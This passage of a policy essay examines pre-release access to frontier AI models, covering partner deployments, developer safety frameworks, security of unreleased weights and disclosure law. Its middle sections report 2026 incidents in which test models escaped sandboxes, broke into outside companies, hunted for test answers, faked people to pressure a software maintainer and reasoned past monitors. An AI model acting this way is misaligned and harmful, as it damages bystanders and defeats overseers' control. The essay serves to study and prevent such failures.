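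Testing continues after launch, because a partner may rewrite the model's instructions every week. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for such fast changes, and new reviews after major changes or serious incidents. For the pharmacy, each new set of instructions could trigger a few hundred test questions, while a new tool or further training would need fresh approval.

### What the developers' own rules require

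OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new models and to existing ones when a significant change in deployment, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, makes the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. Letting a partner retrain a powerful model could therefore require a new review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

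A footnote makes an exception for models below the "High" level of dangerous capability. Versions fine-tuned from them ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant rise in capability. This is sensible for the most severe harms, because OpenAI tested a version of the original model that almost never refused, so the results already allow for a partner damaging the refusals. That reasoning doesn't cover the pharmacy's customers, who could get bad advice from a model far below the "High" level. The exception also doesn't apply to models as capable as Astra.

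OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers somewhat smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further protections. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it will update its safety report if further post-training materially changes what a model can do, or if integrating the model into OpenAI's own systems makes it materially riskier. The document doesn't mention commercial partners or integration into their systems.

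OpenAI added more detail in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes two safety reviews. The first takes place before staff use the model and includes a test of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The second takes place before release to outside users, when OpenAI runs more tests and examines the alerts from staff use. This is a good use of an informed trial, and a partner could do the same with its own employees. But a partner's twenty engineers and its twenty million customers would all seem to count as outside users, although they need very different protection.

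The rules are still changing. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A partner planning a product around a future model has to allow for interruptions like this.

Anthropic has come closer to addressing partners directly. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 set a stricter standard for models that could help people make weapons. It required Anthropic to document how such a model would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports, which mostly assess its own models and practices rather than individual partners' products.

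At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This pause is separate from the training delay that Lotz reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Taken literally, a pause on general release still allows limited previews, so a partner with millions of customers could offer the public a model that Anthropic hasn't generally released. Anthropic could prevent this by counting any product open to the public as a general release. The same definition would help in legislation, since Amodei writes that Anthropic has long wanted risk assessments for "commercially released models".

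The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to review a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached a critical capability level, at which it could cause severe harm without extra protections. A partner's product would count as an external launch, but the framework doesn't appear to set separate conditions for a partner that retrains the model or gives it new tools.

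### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests have stopped at least one launch. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks (relayed in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

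OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That would have made the reported faults more serious, because nobody would have been watching each step. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber capability, so it evidently didn't consider high capability alone a reason to withhold a model. The reported objection was to GPT-6.1's behaviour, which capability tests aren't designed to measure.

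If a partner had launched a product on a checkpoint of GPT-6.1 in early September, then by the end of the month its customers would have been using a model that the developer considered unfit for release. There is no public evidence that any partner did this. A partner can easily avoid the risk by keeping its product private, or limiting it to a small trial with informed users, until the developer has approved the same model for release. It should also keep the product working on an older model, because a company that had prepared for GPT-6.1 would have had to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra in November or launch on another model.

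### Delay, early learning and low-risk products

Partners will object that they need to be ready on launch day, especially if a competitor is. The three stages let them do most of the work before then, since engineers can start on an unfinished checkpoint. Only the final retraining and testing remain, which took the pharmacy about two weeks. That much expert time may be a heavy burden for a small company, but the developer can reduce it by supplying test questions, automated graders and the results of its own capability tests.

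Some delay will remain, and it will sometimes hurt customers, because a better model may give safer advice than the old one they are still using. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI accepts that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases. Competition can also create pressure to weaken safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than its competitor. Partners have no such published limits on which protections they may drop to keep up with a rival.

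Another objection is that companies learn things from real users that they can't learn in a laboratory. Microsoft's Kevin Scott defended the Bing launch this way, and he was partly right, because customers ask questions that testers would never think of. But this is an argument for a trial, and a company can run a trial and still tell users they are part of it.

The size of the trial limits what a partner can learn. Suppose 2,000 people have ten conversations each, and none goes seriously wrong. The partner can then be about 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 3 of every 20,000 conversations. If the public product has a million conversations a day, there could still be up to 150 serious failures daily. A partner could open the product in stages, using the results of each stage to decide whether to begin the next.

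Volunteers also differ from the public. They are likely to be adults who enjoy new technology, and few will be in crisis when they use the product. A partner can't responsibly recruit children or vulnerable people to find out whether an unreleased model is safe, so testers have to role-play as them.

The objection about low-risk products is the most persuasive, since an application that suggests short titles for holiday photographs doesn't need a month of outside testing. But a product's purpose is a poor guide to its risk. If a shoe shop's chatbot lets customers type anything and get a reply of any length, they have access to much of what the underlying model can do, and someone will eventually ask it about something dangerous.

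A partner could qualify for lighter requirements by restricting what its product can do. The photograph application might accept only images and return at most eight words, which leaves little room for dangerous instructions, though it would still need a check for insulting titles. The shoe shop could limit its chatbot to questions about stock, sizes and returns, then have a red team try to make it discuss other subjects. Developers should not use their thresholds for catastrophic risk to decide which products qualify, because almost every partner's product would count as low-risk.

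### Who should be able to withdraw the model

The partner and the developer should each be able to stop the product without the other's consent, because the partner sees its customers' complaints first and the developer may learn from one partner about a fault that affects twenty others. If both had to agree, the company with more to lose from a shutdown could keep a dangerous product running while they argued. Restarting is less urgent, so both should have to agree to it.

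If a cloud company runs the model, it also needs a way to stop it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, and deployers (those that offer models or applications to end users) to secure the systems they control. Each of them should also be able to stop the model on the systems it controls. Governments should be able to order a withdrawal too, but under a published legal standard.

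Someone at the developer who isn't responsible for sales should be able to suspend the model first and explain afterwards. OpenAI's published rules are weaker. Under the Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model in the meantime. Under its newer rules, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may fail. A contract with a partner could list those conditions and require suspension if one occurs.

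Withdrawing a checkpoint can also be dangerous. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That speed is ideal for stopping an agent that is trying to break out of a test, but if a hospital's assistant stopped that quickly, staff might lose a patient's instructions halfway through. Anthropic's customers had a similar problem in June, when the company had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone at short notice.

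Most products should fall back on an older model that has already passed the same tests, or on a person. The partner has to build and test that fallback before launch, because an older model may handle the new tools badly. The partner should also try the switch at least once during the informed trial, when a failure would affect a few thousand people who had been told to expect problems.

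## Security conditions for holding an unreleased model

People have to run a checkpoint before it has passed its tests, often with its safeguards off. This creates three risks. Someone can steal the model or the developer's secrets about how it was made. Someone with authorized access can misuse the model. The model can also cause harm on its own during a test, even if everyone involved is honest and keeps their credentials secure.

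Security rules for outside testers have mostly dealt with theft and misuse. Then, in summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had attacked people or organisations not involved in the test.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. The ratings were developed through three online workshops that RUSI held between October and December 2025. Contributors included 39 experts, among them people from developers, evaluators, governments and the security industry. Google supported the project.

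A rating is high if the access is a main route to the harm, so that an attack would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps considerably but isn't the main route, and low if it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives most of the ratings, with a dash where the experts gave none.

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the agreement |
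|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Medium | High | – |
| Evaluation results | – | Medium | Low | Low | High | – |
| Tools and network connections | – | – | – | – | – | High |
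| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous form of access overall, because someone who has it could remove the model's refusals or plant a backdoor. They consider prompting the model and seeing evaluation results the least dangerous, but stress that no access is free of risk. For example, an attacker could use a list of known weaknesses to decide where to start.

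That ranking depends on how the developer sets up the access. If a tester fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, the changes never reach the public, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. The tester still has a model without refusals, but many testers get one anyway as a helpful-only version. Access that lets a tester copy the weights is harder to make safe, because nobody can recall a stolen file. For most developers, letting testers copy the weights is probably a more serious risk than letting them fine-tune.

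The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and want developers and evaluators to correct them with data on real incidents. Their study leaves out government testers. It also mostly sets aside harm that a model does on its own, which helps explain why the row for tools and network connections is almost empty. A tester who can only send prompts ranks low in the matrix but can still connect the model to a computer with internet access. If the danger is the model's own conduct, that connection matters more than being able to see the model's internals.

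### Which recipients raise which danger

Theft is the main worry with evaluators who can read a model's internals, staff embedded at the developer, and any partner that holds the weights on its own machines. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had vetted, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta had no control over the file once the researchers had it.

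Misuse is a bigger concern with trusted partners than with commercial partners, whose staff usually work behind the normal filters. Trusted partners get looser safeguards and may have hundreds of employees who could use the model. An evaluator with a helpful-only version could do more damage than either kind of partner, but only a few people at the evaluator need access.

Anyone who runs a model as an agent with its safeguards off risks the model itself doing harm. This includes evaluators, government institutes and the developer's own testers. Trusted partners with direct access to Claude Mythos 5 also face this risk because they use it without the cyber filters. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing rules for these partners.

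### Measures against theft and misuse

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is the most useful protection against theft, because testers can send requests to the model without ever holding a copy of it. A thief can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Developers can look for suspicious patterns of requests, but honest evaluators also send thousands of similar prompts, so a pattern alone is weak evidence of distillation.

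When a tester needs to examine a model's weights directly, Hurel and colleagues suggest secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where a user can run software on data but can't copy the data out. The developer can also bring testers into a secure room on its premises, though Charnock and colleagues warn that testers on site will come across more secrets by accident. They suggest keeping testers physically away from operations unrelated to their assessment and limiting what testers may take with them.

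Vetting can exclude people with a known history of theft or ties to a competitor. It works less well against someone with no such history, and it doesn't cover people the developer never meant to admit, such as the group that got into Mythos Preview through a contractor. Security checks therefore need to cover the contractors of both the partner and the developer.

Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make almost every other risk worse, but the remedies are ordinary and cheap. Accounts can expire automatically on the last day of the agreement, testers can log in with a physical security key, and the developer can work through a checklist when a tester leaves. These measures do not stop a tester from misusing the model while the account is valid. Logs of who asked for what help with that, but only if somebody reads them soon enough to act.

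Hurel and colleagues would make developers responsible for nearly all the technical controls and have developers and evaluators share most of the rest. Contracts would require an evaluator to destroy data after the work, report any breach, and tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. The contracts would also protect good-faith researchers from liability. This matters for security as well as fairness, because a tester who fears a lawsuit may not report a mistake.

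### Tests that reached outside systems

The incidents of 2026 happened without anyone stealing or misusing a model. The facts come mainly from the testers' own accounts: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later added a fourth incident to its original three.

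| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic, in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing firm |
| Models that attacked outsiders | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run | An early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model |
| Protections off | Cyber filters, some refusals, the usual system prompt, automatic review of actions and chain-of-thought monitoring | The developers' cyber filters | Cyber filters and the usual monitoring; safety training stayed in place |
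| Internet | Blocked, but the models got through | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Known harm | A break-in at Hugging Face and use of four accounts on other services | Some limited effects, but no real-world harm found | Break-ins at several organisations |
| Time before the tester noticed | 11 days | About 3 days | Up to about 7 months |

OpenAI had several chances to stop testing earlier. In late May, staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), a security alert on 27 June led responders to a test whose agents were passing each other messages and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity disabled a piece of shared software. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet.

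Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Later they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, after Hugging Face had found and stopped the agents without knowing whose they were.

The agents were looking for answers to test questions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. A model that keeps trying a task it can't solve honestly may look for another way to get the answer.

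Afterwards, OpenAI encrypted the research model and withdrew it from research use. It also isolated its test computers more strictly and began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools.

AISI's incident involved fewer runs but a higher rate of bad conduct. It ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the task, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first security alert, but that alert came from general monitoring of its network because nobody was watching the exercise itself.

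Some of AISI's instructions had wrongly implied to the model that no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because Mythos 5 also went beyond the task in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI now requires testers to justify any internet access and checks that tasks are solvable. It is also building monitors that can block an action as it happens.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its models had been told, incorrectly, that they had no internet access. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. The research model broke into another company's systems but stopped once it concluded that they were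 real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to operational mistakes than to faults in the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after further experiments. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked those systems and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models were biased towards explanations that let them continue. If so, correcting the false instruction would have helped but would not have been enough.

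Other developers also had incidents involving Irregular's environment. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which hacked a real target. This was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Meta disclosed that a testing error had put one of its models online, where it exploited a weakness at another company. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular as the testing firm in that case.

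Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests: "You just don't test without monitoring." That is mostly right, but OpenAI did get an alert on 27 June and its staff let the test continue, so monitoring also requires a rule for what staff must do after an alert.

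### Why removing safeguards calls for stronger isolation

Testers have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards when they measure what it can do, but removing them can make harmful conduct far more likely. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, running a model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which it attacked infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

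Suppose a model with its usual protections tries to attack outsiders in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and removing them raises this to 1 in 100. A sandbox (a sealed-off computer on which the model does its work) that stops 99% of attempts would only bring the risk back down to 1 in 10,000. Over 5,000 runs, there would still be about a 39% chance of at least one attack getting out. Testers who remove protections from the model's configuration therefore have to add a lot of protection outside it.

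This calculation is too optimistic if runs can affect each other. At OpenAI, one agent found a way out of the sandbox and told others, so many runs used the same hole, including those of agents that might never have found it themselves.

Some safeguards can stay on during testing. A filter that blocks cyberattacks would interfere with a test of whether the model can carry them out, but a monitor that steps in only when the model goes beyond the permitted targets would not change the score of a model that stays within them. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and the company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke in.

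Monitors can be fooled, however. Anthropic tried new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of conduct. Watching the network also helps. AISI's first alert came from unusual traffic and didn't depend on what the model wrote.

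Checking only a sample of runs is a poor substitute for checking them all. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved an attack. A reviewer who read a random tenth of the runs would have had about a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

The main objection to isolation is that it makes tests less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. AISI opened the connection for that reason, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called its experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Testers can recover some realism by copying useful websites and tools into the sandbox. For anything they can't copy, they could allow connections to a short list of addresses and have a monitor end the run if the model tries any other. Such a test might still underestimate the model somewhat, and testers should say so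 when they report the result.

### The same rules for developers and outsiders

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. The tester verifies all this before each evaluation.
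2. Before the evaluation, the tester has the model look for ways out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirms that every task is solvable.
3. The instructions say what the model may and may not do. They should tell it not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has none.
4. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

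If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. These rules address most of the known causes of the summer's incidents. Their main weakness is that Anthropic asks testers to commit to them but describes no independent check that testers follow them.

The rules also cover only cyber tests. OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their restrictions in May, when one was doing a spreadsheet task that needed files it couldn't reach. Any long task with tools can become impossible by accident, so a developer should isolate tests of such tasks too, though perhaps less strictly.

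Anthropic says it follows the same rules for its own tests. Binding only outsiders would make little sense, because the most damaging incident happened at a developer, and a developer's network holds things that an evaluator's usually doesn't, such as the weights of other models and customers' data. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data, but the agents had full control of a research cluster and were closer to that data than they would have been in any outside tester's sandbox.

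Agreed stopping procedures should also apply to both. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when somebody had to make the case for stopping. An agent can still try hundreds of things in 30 minutes, which is why Anthropic has its monitors block the action first and call a person afterwards. False alarms will ruin some runs, but that is acceptable because a tester can usually repeat a run, while a break-in can't be undone.

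An agreement with an outside evaluator should name the people on each side who can stop a test, and let either side do so without the other's agreement. It should also specify who notifies anyone harmed by a test. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Three days is quick for an internal investigation, but a firm whose passwords have leaked needs to know sooner.

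### Small evaluators and shared facilities

Meeting these security conditions costs money. A university group with four researchers may know more about a particular danger than anyone at a large consultancy, but it probably can't afford to build a hardened sandbox and staff overnight monitoring. Hurel and colleagues propose a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before it gets access, but they cite researchers who worry that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". If only rich organisations can pass, developers will face fewer independent critics, and some of the remaining evaluators will have other business with the developers.

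Security rules should depend partly on the test. A group that sends medical questions to a model without tools needs to manage passwords carefully and store the answers securely. It doesn't need a sealed network, because the model has no means of acting. Anthropic's rules partly follow this principle, since they apply in full only when partners run cyber tests with their own software.

Large organizations were not necessarily safer in 2026 either. OpenAI and AISI both failed to monitor their tests properly, despite having far more money than a university group. Several of the missing precautions were cheap, such as checking that internet access was off and telling the model which targets it could attack. A small group using someone else's well-built sandbox might be safer than a large one that built its own.

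The developer could provide that sandbox, since it has the staff and already holds the weights. But it would then see every question the evaluator asked and could train the next model to pass, so the evaluator would lose some of its independence. On-site work raises the same problem, and Charnock and colleagues note that it also takes up time on both sides, which is hardest for small groups to spare.

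Hurel and colleagues call for shared standards and closer work between evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. A shared facility would go further. An institute or non-profit could maintain a sealed network with trained staff and live monitors, and evaluators could book time on it. Developers would keep the weights and would need to approve the facility's security only once. Evaluators would bring their own tests, which the operator would have to keep from the developer as carefully as it kept the developer's secrets from everyone else.

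A mistake by one supplier, Irregular, exposed outsiders to models from three developers. A shared facility would concentrate mistakes in the same way and attract more thieves than a dozen small offices. But it would also be easier to inspect, and one repair would protect everyone who used it. An outside team should regularly try to break out of it, using the strongest model available. In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, and that one attempt could have succeeded if AISI's systems had been less secure.

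Two or three facilities would be better than one, even at a higher cost, because a fault in a single shared facility could halt outside cyber tests of pre-release models for every developer at once. Anthropic paused such tests of its own models after the July incidents.

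## What is disclosed about early access: contracts, company norms and law

A developer that lets outsiders use an unreleased model can disclose that it gave them access, the terms of that access, what they found, and what it did about the findings. An announcement that outside experts tested a model before release discloses only that they had access. Readers may assume that the terms, findings and response were satisfactory, but the experts might have had three days with one version and no right to publish.

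The table gives the usual position at the end of 2026.

| Disclosure | The public | A regulator | The developer's board | Users of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That outsiders had access | Often for evaluators, less often for commercial partners | The EU's AI Office, for evaluators | Depends on company rules | Depends on the partner |
| The terms | Rarely | The AI Office, for evaluators' access and resources | Depends on company rules | Almost never |
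| The findings | Usually a summary | A fuller report in the EU, a summary in California | Auditors' reports, under a voluntary White House accord | Almost never |
| The response | Sometimes | The AI Office, as part of the developer's safety report | Progress on repairs, under the same accord | Sometimes, through a notice in the product |

Directors can act on a finding that is too dangerous to publish, but only if they hear about it. An OpenAI director learned of Bing's test in India because an employee happened to ask her about it. Users in a trial usually know the least about it. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but it gives users no general right to know that the model is unreleased.

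### What system cards report about testers

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra discloses a fair amount about who tested the model and what they found. It names Gray Swan, a security company, as an outside tester of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. AISI and Apollo Research have their own sections. Some of the findings are unflattering. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that in a minority of cases the model still took actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when its instructions made the limits explicit.

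The card also has a dated change log, with six entries for September. One corrects health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Without the log, someone who read the card on release day could not easily tell that the scores had changed.

A card may still not describe the version a partner uses. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a partner whose product runs on the launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol can't assume that the Sol scores in the Astra card apply to that version. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, published earlier in 2026, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro at all.

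Anthropic has sometimes given more detail about timing. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the dates on which Apollo Research received two checkpoints and acknowledged that Apollo ran out of time and made no formal assessment. Few companies disclose this. For Mythos 5.1, though, the clearest account of an evaluator's access came from METR, which published how long it had access and what kinds of evidence it received. Readers may need both the card and the evaluator's report to find out how thoroughly outsiders examined an Anthropic model.

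Google's disclosures have varied. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, it said outside groups had black-box access for a number of weeks but did not name them. When it announced Gemini 3 that November, it named AISI, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but did not say which checkpoint each group had or for how long. Both documents predate OpenAI's Astra card by about a year or more, so the comparison is a little unfair to Google.

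### A test with all four disclosures

The fullest recent account of a pre-release test is the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which ran the test. It gives the dates, the versions, the main finding and OpenAI's response.

SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, fewer than the 20 business days the EU Code gives as an example, and it had the launch candidates for only about a week of that time.

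It tested several configurations of the model: one without the biological filters, a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards at all, and others with all the safeguards ordinary users would have. In one test, an agent tried to get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With the filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them in the same condition. Sometimes the new model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which is safer than using the real sequence but could still teach a user a method that works on the dangerous one.

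OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the filters off. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users were probably protected even before the update. The people most likely to encounter the fault would have been trusted partners with the filters off, or an attacker who had found a way past them.

How OpenAI made the repair matters to anyone building on the model. If OpenAI retrained the weights, products built on the new checkpoint include the repair. If it changed the model's instructions, a partner that writes its own instructions could lose the repair without noticing.

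SecureBio chose its own methods, though it took OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance from the model. It assessed its work against AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard terms, and described a serious fault without giving instructions that could be misused. The main shortcoming is that SecureBio published on 2 December, 15 days after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on release day, so for two weeks the public had OpenAI's account without SecureBio's.

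AISI's public account of the same model, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), appeared at about the same time and is dated 1 December. It explains that the institute had disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results therefore don't describe the public product. Every report of a dangerous capability should include a statement like that, because readers could otherwise conclude that any customer can use the model to break into a company.

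The fourth disclosure, what the developer did in response, is the hardest to trust when no outsider has checked it. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and that its own external red teamers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is slightly too harsh, because the red teamers' confirmation is some evidence, even if OpenAI engaged them. Still, SecureBio's second round of tests is much better evidence that a repair worked.

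Sometimes the public learns how a company responded to safety warnings only from a leak. In September 2026 the New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A system card contains what a company chooses to disclose about a model, so it is unlikely to include a dispute among staff over whether to test the model properly.

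### Commercial partners

Developers disclose much less about commercial partners. When OpenAI launched Astra, a limited set of organisations got access days before most paying users, according to The Next Web (2026). Astra's card does not mention these organisations in its safety overview or in its section headings on training, model behaviour, alignment and monitoring.

Launch announcements disclose more, in a way. The comments Anthropic published from early customers of Fable 5 showed that some customers had early access, but comments selected for a launch are advertising. Anthropic would be unlikely to quote a customer that had found the model unreliable, and such a customer might not want to annoy its supplier by complaining in public.

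A useful disclosure would state how many commercial partners had the model, when the first one got it, and whether any partner let its own customers use it before release. It would not need to name the partners or describe their products. If OpenAI and Microsoft had published this information about GPT-4 in early 2023, people using the new Bing would have known five weeks sooner that it ran on GPT-4.

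### What confidentiality agreements restrict

Outsiders rarely see access contracts, so a reader of a favourable report often can't tell whether the contract would have allowed an unfavourable one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public material.

A typical nondisclosure agreement covers the tester's prompts and the model's answers, as did the one for OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak prize. It usually also covers the model's existence and name, and anything the tester learns about how the developer built it. A commercial partner's contract may also bar the partner from publishing comparisons with other models or using the answers to train a competing model.

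Most of this confidentiality is reasonable for a while, since announcing an unreleased model's name does nothing for safety. The harmful clauses are those that have no end date or that require the developer to approve the tester's conclusions. An agreement could avoid both by listing what stays secret, setting a date from which the tester can publish the rest, and allowing the tester to warn a regulator at any time.

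That last permission should be explicit, because a frightened tester won't want to rely on a lawyer's reading of the general law. Several existing laws do offer some protection:

- **Trade secrets.** The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a trade secret, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, so this won't cover every worrying finding.
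- **Whistleblowing in California.** SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, protects a developer's employees if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator from METR who works in Anthropic's offices is still METR's employee and is probably not covered.
- **Whistleblowing in the EU.** The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches. The directive extends to contractors and people working for them, which makes it a better fit for outside testers.
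- **Computer crime.** Since 2022, the policy of the US Justice Department has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. A company can still sue, and testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not count as security research.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who study a released model and follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service. This promise is part of the Code's provisions on access after release, so a tester with an unreleased model depends much more on the contract.

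Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith testers who follow established practices. They say these should avoid "a liability gap", which is sensible because somebody has to pay if a test damages a stranger's computers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unauthorised computer access and argue that OpenAI can't use its models' autonomy as a defence. A safe harbour could protect testers from a developer that dislikes their findings while leaving the victims of a careless test free to sue.

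### EU law

The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research, testing and development until a model goes on the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model goes on the market when a company first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anybody pays.

By that definition, a developer that gives a European company an unreleased version of its model to use in a product has probably put the model on the market, even if both call it a preview. Access for an evaluator would normally count as testing. A small pilot with real customers is harder to classify, since the developer would call it a test but the customers would be using a product. A preview confined to the United States would not trigger the duty.

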